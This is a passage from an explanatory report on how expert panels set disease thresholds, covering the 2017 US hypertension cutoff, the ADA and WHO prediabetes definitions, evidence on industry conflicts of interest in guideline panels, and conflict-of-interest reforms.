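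In December 2017, the American Academy of Family Physicians nonetheless declined to endorse the guideline, partly because Whelton had chaired SPRINT's steering committee and then chaired the panel that used SPRINT to change the target. The academy wrote that several other panel members also had intellectual conflicts, and that the organizers had addressed ties to industry but had not considered these conflicts. Jackson Wright and Jeff Williamson, the first two names on the SPRINT paper, were on the panel. The heart organizations had also commissioned a separate committee to review the evidence, and another SPRINT author was the review's lead author.

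The AAFP also objected to how the panel had used the evidence. The panel made more than 100 recommendations but commissioned systematic reviews on only four questions, and the reviewers didn't assess the harms of treating to a lower blood pressure. The academy also thought the panel had given SPRINT too much weight. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they may stop when chance has inflated the results. An earlier trial, ACCORD, had compared the same two targets in 4,733 people with diabetes and found 12% fewer cardiovascular events with the lower target, a difference that could have been due to chance.

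Leaving harms out of the review and relying heavily on one trial are choices one might expect from people who had spent years on that trial. But a panel without conflicts of interest could have made the same choices for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of time.

The organizers had partly addressed the problem. In *The fallacy of expert-centered guidelines*, family physician Kenny Lin (2017) wrote that Whelton gave up the chair when SPRINT came up, but could apparently still join the discussion and vote. Lin had met Whelton and admired his intelligence and even temper, but worried that anyone would struggle to see the harms of a lower cutoff if their scientific reputation depended on not seeing them.

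The best reply is that SPRINT's results were good enough to justify a change regardless of who chaired the panel. It was a large randomized trial, and the committee that confirmed heart attacks and strokes didn't know which group a patient belonged to. There were 155 deaths in the intensive-treatment group and 210 in the standard-treatment group, and an investigator's hopes can have little effect on a count of deaths. The panel's evidence reviewers, who also looked at other trials, concluded that a systolic target below 130 may reduce heart attacks, strokes and heart failure. The AAFP, however, saw a possible small benefit for cardiovascular events overall, but none for heart attacks or deaths.

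John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for criticizing weak medical research, called the AAFP's concern legitimate in an interview for MDedge's *Hypertension guidelines unlikely to hold sway with PCPs*. But he said that only people who know nothing about a subject have no intellectual conflicts. He saw the real danger as a panel on which nearly everyone already favors the same policy, and he doubted that the guideline's panel fit that description. He was also skeptical that ordinary medical practices could deliver the guideline's benefits.

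Groups including the AAFP had declined to join the panel, partly because they were worried about conflicts of interest. The decision was principled, but it removed some of the people most likely to argue for a higher cutoff. If the panel did lean toward a lower one, these critics contributed to that by staying out.

The critics had intellectual stakes of their own. Eight months before the heart organizations published their guideline, the AAFP and the American College of Physicians (ACP) had published one that told doctors to aim for less than 150 in most patients aged 60 or over. Endorsing the new guideline would have meant abandoning advice less than a year old. The ACP also rejected the new target in January 2018, and MDedge reported that it objected to "labeling nearly half the U.S. [adult] population as unwell". James, who criticized the guideline in *The problem with blood pressure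 guidelines*, had co-chaired the 2014 panel that recommended 150 for older patients. Specialists complained that three of the seven people who wrote the family physicians' guideline had never published an article on hypertension.

Hypertension experts with no stake in the answer are hard to find, but some ways of involving them are better than others. Whelton could have presented SPRINT to the panel, answered questions and left before the vote. He had a conflict of interest by the National Academies' definition, and the AAFP didn't need to prove that it had influenced him.

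There is some evidence that a wish to vindicate SPRINT didn't dominate the panel's decision. The panel could have adopted the trial's own target of 120, but it chose 130, which fits the trial fairly well after allowing for how ordinary clinics measure blood pressure. The case for treating high-risk people to that level was strong, but the case for diagnosing low-risk people at 130 was much weaker because SPRINT hadn't studied them. A review of the harms would have been most useful for that low-risk group.

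### Where the line is now

European cardiologists looked at much the same evidence and kept the old definition. James notes that the European Society of Cardiology had declined to endorse the American guideline. In the society's own 2024 guideline, hypertension still starts at 140/90. The society put people with a systolic pressure of 120 to 139, or a diastolic pressure of 70 to 89, into a new category called "elevated blood pressure". It recommends drugs for those at or above 130/80 if their cardiovascular risk is high and three months of healthier living hasn't helped. For most patients on treatment, it recommends a systolic pressure of 120 to 129 if they can tolerate it.

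In practice, this is close to what the American guideline recommended in 2017 for high-risk patients. The American and European guidelines differ most clearly in how they label everyone else. A low-risk person with a reading of 134/78 has hypertension under the American guideline and elevated blood pressure under the European one.

The 2025 AHA/ACC guideline kept the existing definition of hypertension. Stage 1 still starts at 130/80 and stage 2 at 140/90, according to MDLinx's *Operationalizing the 2025 AHA/ACC hypertension guideline* (2026). TCTMD's *New ACC/AHA Hypertension Guidelines Still Urge Early Treatment but With Some Twists* identifies Daniel Jones as the chair of the 2025 panel. Jones had served on the 2017 panel and coauthored the study that counted the people newly labeled as hypertensive.

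The cutoff stayed the same in 2025, but the advice on drugs changed. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) gives below 130/80 as the overall treatment goal for all adults, and introduces a calculator, called PREVENT, for estimating a patient's ten-year risk. It also advises doctors to offer drugs to people whose estimated risk is under 7.5% if their blood pressure is still 130/80 or higher after three to six months of lifestyle changes. In 2017, most people in that position received only a diagnosis and some advice about diet and exercise.

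## What happened when prediabetes was defined and then widened?

Unlike hypertension, prediabetes is a label for people who don't have the disease it refers to. Their blood sugar is above normal but below the cutoff for diabetes, and the label is a warning that they are more likely than others to cross it. An early-warning threshold in AI similarly comes before the one that triggers safeguards.

The cutoff for a warning stage such as prediabetes has a weaker basis than the cutoff for a disease. In 1997 an expert committee lowered the fasting cutoff for diabetes from 140 milligrams per deciliter to 126. Damage to the retina, a typical complication of diabetes, starts to become more common at about that level, as Relias Media's *Do You Know the Difference Between Impaired Fasting Glucose and Impaired Glucose* explains. There is no comparable change at the level where prediabetes begins. Richter,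 Hemmingsen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Development of type 2 diabetes mellitus in people with intermediate hyperglycaemia* that type 2 diabetes can itself be seen as a risk factor for later illness, which makes prediabetes a risk factor for a risk factor.

Doctors can test for prediabetes in three ways. One test measures blood glucose after an overnight fast, and another measures it two hours after a sugary drink. The third, HbA1c, measures how much of the blood's hemoglobin has glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Often a person has prediabetes according to one test but not another.

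The oldest category, impaired glucose tolerance, dates from 1979 and means a two-hour reading of 140 to 199. A US expert group introduced the name to avoid the stigma of the word "diabetes". The American Diabetes Association (ADA) brought the word back in 2001 by coining "prediabetes" to raise awareness, according to Fronteras Desk's *Investigative Report Calls Prediabetes A ‘Dubious Diagnosis’* (2019).

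### From 110 to 100

The ADA's 1997 committee also created a category called impaired fasting glucose for people with a fasting reading of 110 to 125. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it two years later. Genuth, Alberti and colleagues (2003) lowered the bottom of the range to 100 on the ADA's behalf in *Follow-up Report on the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus*.

The committee would ideally have put the line where the risk of harm rises sharply, but the data showed no such point. In one study of young Israeli men, the risk of diabetes was already climbing at readings below 90. So the committee took data from four populations, followed for about five years, and looked for the cutoff with the highest value of

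sensitivity + specificity

Sensitivity is the share of future diabetes patients who are above the cutoff, and specificity is the share of everyone else who are below it. The best cutoff was just under 100.

The formula contains an implicit value judgment. Suppose 10 people in 100 will develop diabetes. Missing one of them lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points, while wrongly labeling one of the other 90 lowers specificity by only about one point. The formula therefore gives one missed case the same weight as nine false alarms. This ratio depends only on how common diabetes is, not on how much harm either mistake does. It might be a good trade if the label leads only to a leaflet about exercise, but a bad one if it leads to years of pills.

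The committee also wanted the fasting test to agree better with the two-hour test, and it partly succeeded. In a Danish study, the change raised the share of people with impaired glucose tolerance who also had impaired fasting glucose from 25% to 60%. But the new threshold also added so many people without impaired glucose tolerance that the share of those with impaired fasting glucose who had both conditions fell from 25% to 20%.

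WHO reviewed the change and kept 110. Its *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006) objected to choosing a cutoff on statistical grounds alone and calculated that the lower line would put another 20 million Chinese people aged 40 to 64 in the category. People between the two lines had about a 15% chance of developing diabetes within five years, compared with 30% for those above the old line. The gap was much wider in another study, where 5.7 per thousand men just below the old line developed diabetes each year, compared with 43.2 per thousand above it. WHO also discouraged the term "pre-diabetes", partly because many people with the label never develop the disease.

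Five of the 19 people who signed the 2003 report also sat on WHO's group, although the ADA was unable to send the representative WHO had asked for. Members may not agree with everything their committee publishes, but with this overlap, the two organizations probably didn't disagree because one side didn't know the evidence. WHO noted that the ADA advises health professionals in one country, while its own advice is for the whole world. Under WHO's rules, the group also had to consider costs and whole populations.

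### From 6.0 to 5.7

The same thing happened with HbA1c. The ADA and two international diabetes organizations appointed a committee of 21 experts, eight of whom had signed the 2003 report. *International expert committee report on the role of the A1C assay* (Nathan, Balkau and colleagues, 2010) sets out the committee's conclusions, which first appeared in 2009. The committee proposed 6.5% as the cutoff for diabetes and classed people between 6.0% and 6.4% as at very high risk. According to MDedge, it suggested avoiding the concept of prediabetes because risk rises steadily with no natural starting point. David Nathan, the report's first author, told Medical Economics that prediabetes was "not a great term to use".

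In January 2010, the ADA adopted the 6.5% cutoff for diabetes but started prediabetes at 5.7%, as I.M. Matters' *ADA supports A1C for diabetes diagnosis* (2010) reported. *Glycated Hemoglobin and Prediabetes*, a review published in June 2026, offers some support for starting at 5.7%. It concludes that 5.7% catches more of the people who will develop diabetes, while 6.0% better identifies those likely to develop it soon. Its direct comparison of the two cutoffs relies mainly on one group of patients.

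The 0.3-point difference can greatly change how many people are classified as high risk. *The Association between HbA1c and Cardiovascular Disease Markers*, a study of 1,187 people in a remote Indigenous Australian community, found 195 at high risk using the committee's threshold and up to 568 using the ADA's.

### How many people get the label

The table compares the three definitions. The American figures, which WHO cited in 2006, cover only the fasting test. The Chinese figures come from *Associations of Different Definitions of Prediabetes and Diabetes*, an April 2026 analysis of 141,945 adults tested in 2013.

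| Body | Fasting glucose (mg/dL) | Two-hour glucose (mg/dL) | HbA1c | Share labeled, US | Share labeled, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 100–125 | 140–199 | 5.7–6.4% | 28.5% | 36.2% |
| WHO | 110–125 | 140–199 | Not used | 9.5% | 16.4% |
| International Expert Committee | Not used | Not used | 6.0–6.4% | – | 3.0% |

The ADA's definition covers twelve times as many Chinese adults as the expert committee's. Part of the gap arises because the ADA uses more tests and counts anyone who is in the range on any of its three. *The epidemic of pre-diabetes* (Yudkin and Montori, 2014) gives an even higher figure for the ADA's definition in China, more than half of adults, or about 493 million people.

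The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now estimates that 115.2 million U.S. adults, more than two in five, have prediabetes. Eight in ten of them don't know it, according to CDC's *A U.S. Report Card* (February 2026). Farouk's *CDC report* covered an earlier estimate of 86 million. Such increases don't always mean that people's health has changed. *About 1 in 3 U.S. Teens Now Have Prediabetes* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the estimate for teenagers rose from 18% to nearly a third partly because the CDC had changed its method, which it described in a 600-word online summary.

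The International Diabetes Federation now also counts a reading of about 155 or higher one hour after the sugary drink as prediabetes, according to *Type 2 diabetes mellitus in adults*, a review of research on the disease.

### Does acting early help?

The best-known evidence comes from the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large American trial that randomly assigned people to intensive coaching on diet and exercise, the old and cheap diabetes drug metformin, or a placebo. Coaching reduced new cases of diabetes by 58%, and metformin reduced them by about half as much. Center for Health Journalism's *Will diagnosing millions more Americans as prediabetic really make things better?* (2016) cites the coaching result in support of the program while questioning the value of the prediabetes label.

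The trial's participants were at higher risk than many people now labeled prediabetic. They had to be overweight, have impaired glucose tolerance on the two-hour test, and have a fairly high fasting reading. Someone with a fasting reading of 105 and a normal two-hour result could not have joined, nor could someone whose only abnormal result was an HbA1c of 5.8%.

In 2006, WHO found extensive trial evidence that treatment could prevent or delay diabetes in people with impaired glucose tolerance, but none for the group defined by the ADA's new fasting threshold. There was some evidence for the narrower fasting category. The DREAM trial found that the drug rosiglitazone reduced progression to diabetes or death in people with a fasting reading of 110 to 125, even if their two-hour result was normal.

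The CDC's *Prediabetes*, a leaflet updated in February 2026, nevertheless tells everyone with the condition that losing weight through healthy eating and exercise can halve their risk of type 2 diabetes. That may be true, and the advice is sensible for almost anyone who is overweight. But, as with blood pressure drugs, how much a person benefits depends on their starting risk.

### Who goes on to develop diabetes?

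Richter and colleagues answered this for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. They combined 103 studies that followed people for one to 24 years. The table shows how many people developed diabetes within five years under each definition of prediabetes, with the margin of uncertainty.

| Definition | Developed diabetes within five years |
|---|---|
| Fasting glucose 100–125 | 18% (10–27%) |
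| Fasting glucose 110–125 | 26% (19–33%) |
| HbA1c 5.7–6.4% | 25% (18–32%) |
| HbA1c 6.0–6.4% | 38% (26–51%) |
| Impaired glucose tolerance | 39% (25–53%) |
| Impaired fasting glucose and impaired glucose tolerance | 50% (37–63%) |

If a program halved the risk, it would prevent 25 cases of diabetes over five years among 100 people in the last row, but only nine among 100 in the first. People with a fasting reading between 100 and 109 would probably benefit even less, because the first row also includes everyone above 110.

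In studies lasting up to five years, between 33% and 59% of people with prediabetes also returned to normal. Some had probably improved their health, but others may never have had a lasting problem. WHO cites two studies that repeated the fasting test within six weeks. Only 64% of people in one and 51% in the other were still in the impaired range, and most of the rest were normal.

The prediabetes label does help predict diabetes. Richter and colleagues found that people with a fasting blood sugar of 100 to 125 mg/dL developed diabetes at about four times the rate of people with normal blood sugar. They had low confidence in the exact figure because many studies hadn't properly accounted for differences in age, weight and exercise.

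### The critics and the money

In 2014, Yudkin and Montori argued that the ADA's wider definitions had doubled or tripled the number of people with prediabetes, although no study had tested whether lifestyle changes or drugs helped the newly added groups. They warned that the label could harm people's self-image, insurance and job prospects, and expose them to the costs and side effects of treatment. They preferred to prevent diabetes by changing how whole societies live. Marx (2024), a health researcher diagnosed because of slightly raised blood sugar despite having no other risk factors, described the confusion and anxiety that followed.

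The investigative journalist Charles Piller argued in *Science* in March 2019 that the diagnosis had turned healthy people into patients and had been compromised by financial ties between drug companies, the ADA and its experts. According to Everyday Health, his article revived an older debate about the role of profit in the diagnosis. Current and former chairs of the committee that updates the ADA's standards of care defended prediabetes as a useful way to tell people about their future risk, and said that the ADA based its advice on the best current evidence.

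Some of Piller's numbers are weaker than his general point. He wrote that CDC data showed less than 2% of people with prediabetes progressing to diabetes each year, which would be under 10% in five years. The CDC's own public estimate was 15% to 30%, which is closer to the Cochrane results of 18% for the ADA's fasting definition and 25% for its HbA1c definition. But many of the Cochrane studies took place in countries where the risk may differ from America's. Medical Xpress' *Is prediabetes really a medical condition that needs attention?* (2019) repeats another of his comparisons, between 16 million people with prediabetes in the UK and 3.3 million with type 2 diabetes. This comparison is weak evidence about progression because it doesn't track the same people over time.

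Personal payments can't easily explain why the ADA and WHO chose different cutoffs, because five experts served on both groups and any payments to them would have been the same for both. An institutional interest is more plausible, since an organization that campaigns against diabetes gains attention, and perhaps donations, when more people are classified as at risk. But the ADA's choice also fits a sincere belief that missing a future patient was worse than worrying a healthy one.

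### When the warning becomes the target

A warning label like prediabetes is supposed to lead to monitoring and advice, but doctors can also start treating the number that defines it. In an analysis of the Diabetes Prevention Program that Richter and colleagues discuss, people whose blood sugar returned to normal at least once during the program went on to develop diabetes at less than half the rate of those whose blood sugar never did. One commentator suggested that doctors should aim to return patients' blood sugar to normal and then watch for a relapse, as if prediabetes were a disease. But the people who returned to normal may have been at lower risk to begin with.

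Prevention trials in prediabetes have mostly counted new diagnoses of diabetes, whereas SPRINT, the main trial behind the lower hypertension cutoff, counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Because diabetes is diagnosed from blood sugar, a drug that lowers blood sugar will tend to delay the diagnosis, whether or not it prevents the blindness, kidney failure and heart disease that make diabetes worth preventing. Yudkin and Montori called it a "leap of faith" to assume that treating people newly labeled with prediabetes would reduce illness and death. Richter and colleagues warned that some doctors were already giving people with prediabetes drugs that could harm them, without good evidence that the benefits outweighed the harms.

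## Do panels with industry ties draw wider definitions?

Drug-company money doesn't obviously explain either the lower cutoff for hypertension or the wider definition of prediabetes, but two cases are too few to establish how panels usually behave. That would require comparing many panels, with and without industry ties, to see which widened their definitions more often. Researchers have made such comparisons for drug recommendations and votes on drug approval, but the study that looked most directly at disease definitions had no comparison group.

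### Ten definitions widened, one narrowed

Moynihan and colleagues started with the ten most costly adult diseases in the United States, the top 20 classes of drugs and the 25 individual drugs on which the country spent most. They dropped anything too broad to have a single definition, such as cancer or back problems, which left 16 common conditions. For each, they looked for the most recent publication since 2000 in which a panel backed by a recognized American organization had reviewed the definition. They found none for osteoarthritis or HIV. For the other 14 conditions, they found 16 publications by 15 panels.

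All six researchers then judged whether each proposed change would tend to widen the definition, for example by lowering a threshold or adding symptoms. They agreed that ten publications widened a definition, one narrowed one, and the other five had an unclear effect. In 2003, one panel widened a definition by creating a category called "pre-hypertension" for people whose blood pressure doctors had previously considered normal. Another dropped a rule that had kept bereaved people from being diagnosed with depression, and another let doctors diagnose multiple sclerosis from a single scan.

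Fourteen of the panels published disclosures, and on average 75% of their members had ties to drug, device or similar companies. The share ranged from none to all. Half of the members with ties were tied to seven or more companies, and people with ties led 12 of the panels. The companies tied to the most members nearly always had or were developing a product for the condition under discussion. For instance, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis all sold blood pressure drugs, and each had ties to eight of the 11 people on the panel that created the category of pre-hypertension.

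Six of the 15 panels briefly mentioned possible harms from their changes, but none assessed those harms rigorously. The panel that raised the age of onset for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder noted that more people might get the diagnosis, but expected the increase to be negligible. The lack of rigorous assessment is worrying regardless of who pays the panel's members, because a panel that doesn't weigh the harms of a diagnosis has little reason to stop widening its definition.

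Moynihan and colleagues say that their data don't show that the ties caused the widening. All 16 publications proposed changes, partly because the researchers kept looking for a change whenever the latest panel had proposed none. They therefore couldn't compare these panels with panels that had left definitions alone. If 75% of the members of that second group also had ties, ties wouldn't help predict a panel's decision. That is quite possible, because three-quarters may be the usual share among senior specialists.

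A crude comparison within the 16 publications shows no sign of a link either. In the eight publications that widened a definition and for which Moynihan and colleagues list a percentage, about 72% of panel members had ties on average. In the six that narrowed a definition or had an unclear effect, the average was about 73%. But leaving out the diabetes committee, which reported no ties, raises that 73% to 88%, so there are far too few publications to settle the question. On the one panel that narrowed a definition, for anemia in people with kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties.

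### Comparing experts with and without ties

Other researchers have compared recommendations, rather than definitions, from people with and without conflicts. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues gathered 21 such studies in Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020). They calculated a relative risk by dividing the rate at which documents with financial conflicts favored a drug or device by the rate for documents without such conflicts. A relative risk of 1 means no difference.

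| Type of document | Number compared | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four types pooled | – | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

If half of the guidelines without conflicts recommended a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63% of the guidelines with conflicts did. But 86 guidelines are too few for a precise estimate. The confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, goes from 7% fewer favorable recommendations to 69% more. Conflicts could therefore make no difference to guidelines or a large one, so the result isn't evidence that they are harmless.

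Pooling all four types of document gives a narrower interval, which excludes 1. This is better evidence that conflicts and favorable recommendations are associated in medicine. However, Nejstgaard and colleagues hadn't planned the pooled analysis in advance, and its average is meaningful only if guideline panels and editorial writers are similar enough to combine.

Pooling also can't fix a problem with the underlying studies, 15 of which may have compared documents that differed in more than their conflicts of interest. For example, if companies hire more experts in fields where drugs work well, guidelines in those fields will have more conflicts and more favorable recommendations, even if the money affects nobody's judgment.

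Hidden ties could distort the estimate in the other direction. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. If researchers counted some of these people as free of conflicts, the real difference could be larger than measured.

### Ties to one company or to many

Votes on drug committees allow a closer comparison, because everyone at a meeting considers the same drug and hears the same evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. It doesn't have to take their advice but follows it in full 84% of the time, according to *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024).

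Two earlier studies had found no significant link between FDA advisory committee members' financial ties and their votes. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company behind the drug had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in that company's favor as members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties.

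The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) puts the chance of voting for the company at 52% for committee members overall, 63% for those with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on an advisory board only for that company. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a press release about the same study, reports that members who owned part of the company or were paid to speak for it also tended to vote more favorably, if they had no ties to competitors. Members who had taken honoraria from both the company and its competitors were less likely to favor the company than members with no ties.

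A likely explanation is that an adviser with a single client wants that client's drug to succeed, while an adviser with several rival clients has interests on both sides of the vote, because the drug's competitors would often prefer a rejection. Ties to many companies can still be a problem on a guideline panel, because lowering a disease cutoff gives every company that sells a treatment for the disease more potential customers. A panelist with ties to seven companies, the median in Moynihan and colleagues' study, could therefore have several interests that all favor the wider definition.

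The 84% figure doesn't prove that serving on an advisory board changed anyone's mind, since a company is likely to invite people who already think well of its drugs. The results also depend on what counts as a tie. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow measure of a conflict, but less likely under a broader measure.

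### How a panel might come to lean

A panel can favor industry without any member changing their mind if whoever picks the panel chooses people who already agree with industry. *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, a study of guidelines on prescribing opioids, checks for "panel stacking", the exclusion of people likely to disagree. Six guidelines showed signs of it, because fewer than one in ten of their panelists had expertise in addiction. Only one of the six also met the study's criterion for a financial warning, at least two panelists with recent drug-company funding, so checking only for payments would have missed the other five.

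Companies also have reasons to seek out future panel members. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of one society's advice on Lyme disease, quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook's advice that companies identify influential people who can "help draft treatment guidelines". If a company hires an expert because she already likes its drugs, the payment did not cause her opinion, and she would probably vote the same way without the money.

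Money can change opinions too, often without the person noticing. The New York Times describes a study of doctors who took all-expenses-paid trips to two symposia on new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said that accepting such an invitation wouldn't influence their use of the drugs. Their prescriptions for the drugs then nearly tripled, a far larger rise than in the country as a whole. The doctors may have learned something useful at the symposia, but they were poor judges of whether the trips would affect them. In another study, only 5% of radiation oncologists thought that gifts might influence them, while a third thought that gifts would influence their peers. A panelist could be swayed in the same way without choosing money over patients, just by finding the trials that favor treatment a little more convincing than the trials that don't.

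Specialists may also believe in the work they are paid to do. The Cochrane review includes one study of this, covering 12 breast cancer guidelines. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so the difference could be due to chance. Income and belief are hard to separate here, because a radiologist may earn money from screening but may also have seen many patients whose tumors it caught early and few whom it harmed. *The path for medical associations to sponsor trustworthy guidelines* lists both kinds of bias, from clinicians whose funding depends on providing care and from academics with a stake in their own findings. Researchers know comparatively little about intellectual conflicts in guidelines, as Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023) note in *Intellectual conflicts of interest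 among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*.

### An experiment with jars of coins

Experts choose their own industry ties, which makes it hard to tell how those ties affect them. In an experiment, researchers can assign incentives at random. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) did this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* to test disclosure, a common remedy for conflicts of interest.

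Cain describes the experiment in detail in a dissertation. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely and suggested what it was worth. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down a guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In some sessions with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type disclosed it to the estimator. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

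| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their suggestions, and they inflated them more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, so estimators didn't make enough allowance for the extra exaggeration. (Their average guess of $18.14 looks almost perfect because guesses that were too high and too low canceled out. Individual guesses were further from the truth than in the other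 groups.)

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call moral licensing, is that advisers may feel that misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned. The second is that advisers may exaggerate deliberately because they expect the other person to discount their advice.

Anonymous students with a few dollars at stake are a poor stand-in for cardiologists, who have reputations and patients to consider. But the main finding has held up in at least one replication. Sunita Sah repeated a later version of the experiment, in which advisers suggested house prices, and again found that disclosure made their advice more biased. Disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates of the people they advised. When Sah pooled the new results with the original ones, however, those people were financially worse off with disclosure.

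Disclosure can also help. In other experiments, it reduced bias when advisers believed that their clients should come first (Sah, 2019, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*). Sah and Loewenstein found that having to disclose a conflict led advisers to avoid it when they could. Disclosure may therefore affect an expert who is deciding whether to take a consulting job more than one who already has it.

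Even attentive readers may not know how to account for a disclosed conflict. *Study: Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) reports an experiment in which disclosed conflicts did not change how reviewers for a journal rated research papers. Readers of a guideline have a harder task, because they can see that a panelist consulted for seven companies but not what cutoff the panel would have chosen if she hadn't.

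### Do ties follow expertise?

The best defense of industry ties is that companies hire the people who know most, so a panel that excludes those people will know less. *Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, provides good evidence for the first part of this argument. It found that FDA committee members with industry ties published more and received more government research grants than other members. In a statistical model of voting that separated skill from bias, ties were associated with both greater skill and more votes in favor of drugs, but removing the ties would have had only a small effect on the votes.

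Cooper and Golec studied what happened after Congress effectively excluded FDA committee members with conflicts. The average member's expertise fell sharply, and members became more likely to vote for approval. If industry ties had been the main reason for favorable votes, members should have become less likely to vote that way. Perhaps the excluded experts had been better at spotting a drug's weaknesses.

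A Japanese panel writing guidelines on gout and high uric acid let members who had received between 500,000 and 5 million yen from companies join the discussion but not vote. For *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict*, Hisatome, Hamada and colleagues (2023) asked the eight members with relevant conflicts to cast experimental votes on three questions about drugs that lower uric acid. For patients with kidney disease, seven of the eight favored the drugs, as did 17 of the 18 members without conflicts. For patients with high blood pressure or heart failure, all eight opposed the drugs, and strong opposition was more common among them than among the 18.

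This is reassuring but weak evidence. The eight knew that their votes wouldn't count and that someone would analyze them later, which gave them a good reason to be strict. They also took part in the discussion, where they could have influenced the other 18. Three of the study's ten authors, including Hisatome, had received money from drug companies themselves.

The defense also assumes that companies pay for the expertise a panel needs. Someone who has run trials of a blood pressure drug may know little about what happens to healthy people who are told they are ill. Many panel members in Moynihan and colleagues' study had industry ties, yet none of the panels rigorously assessed the harms of a wider definition.

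How committee members weigh errors may matter more than how much they know. Canen and Iaryczower estimated how often each FDA committee reaches the right answer. The worst committees did badly almost entirely because of how their members weighed a wrong approval against a wrong rejection, not because they had worse information. Choosing a disease cutoff involves a similar judgment, since the panel must weigh missed patients against needless diagnoses, and more expertise in a drug doesn't settle how to weigh them.

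### Association and cause

Much of the newer work counts industry ties without testing their effects. Murayama (2023), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest Among the Authors of the Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found that all 27 authors of Japan's 2020 rheumatoid arthritis guideline had received personal payments from drug companies, worth about $3.7 million over five years. According to *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards had 25 authors, 13 of whom had financial conflicts within the previous three years.

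Committee members who represent the public can have industry ties too. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy organization that took drug-company money. At 11% of the meetings, the money came from the company whose drug was under review. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these representatives voted differently, but their findings suggest some people who look independent in other studies may not be.

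Comparing a guideline before and after its organizers tighten their conflict-of-interest rules comes closer to testing whether conflicts affect recommendations. *ENGINE*, a proposal for future surgical guidelines, describes one such case, in which strong recommendations fell from 27% of the total in one edition to 5% in the next. Most of those that disappeared had rested on low-quality evidence. Stricter rules may have made the panel more cautious, but new evidence or different members could also explain some of the change.

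Only the coin-jar experiment clearly shows that an incentive caused biased advice, because the researchers assigned the incentives at random. However, its advisers were students. Among real experts, Pham-Kanter found that ties to a single company were associated with favorable votes, and the Cochrane review found that financial conflicts were associated with favorable recommendations across several kinds of document. Both associations could partly reflect whom companies choose to hire. The evidence doesn't yet establish even an association between industry ties and wider disease definitions. A direct test would compare the ties of panels that widened a definition with those of panels that reviewed one and left it unchanged.

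## Which reforms of medical panels were tried, and did they work?

Medical organizations changed how they run guideline panels without waiting for that test. Most of their reforms limit who may sit on a panel, chair it or vote. Another adds questions that a panel should answer before it moves a cutoff, and one proposal would put family doctors in charge. Each is a reasonable response to a known problem, but little evidence shows that any has changed where panels set their cutoffs.

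### The 2011 standards

A study published in 2000 found that two-thirds of 431 guidelines from medical specialty societies gave no information about the people on the panels that wrote them, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). The institute responded with standards for running a panel.

Before the organizers pick a panel, every candidate should declare in writing any current or planned activity that could create a conflict. Conflicts can come from consulting fees, shares, research grants, earnings from the services under discussion, and ties through an employer or patient group. Before work begins, the members discuss one another's conflicts, and each explains how their own could affect the guideline. They should also sell any investments in companies that the guideline could affect, and should not take part in those companies' marketing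 or serve on their advisory boards.

The institute said that, whenever possible, nobody on the panel should have a conflict. It made an exception for panels that can't do their work otherwise, such as those that need specialists who earn much of their income from the treatment in question. Even then, members with conflicts should be in the minority, and the chair should have none. An expert with unique knowledge and a conflict can advise the panel or review its drafts without joining it.

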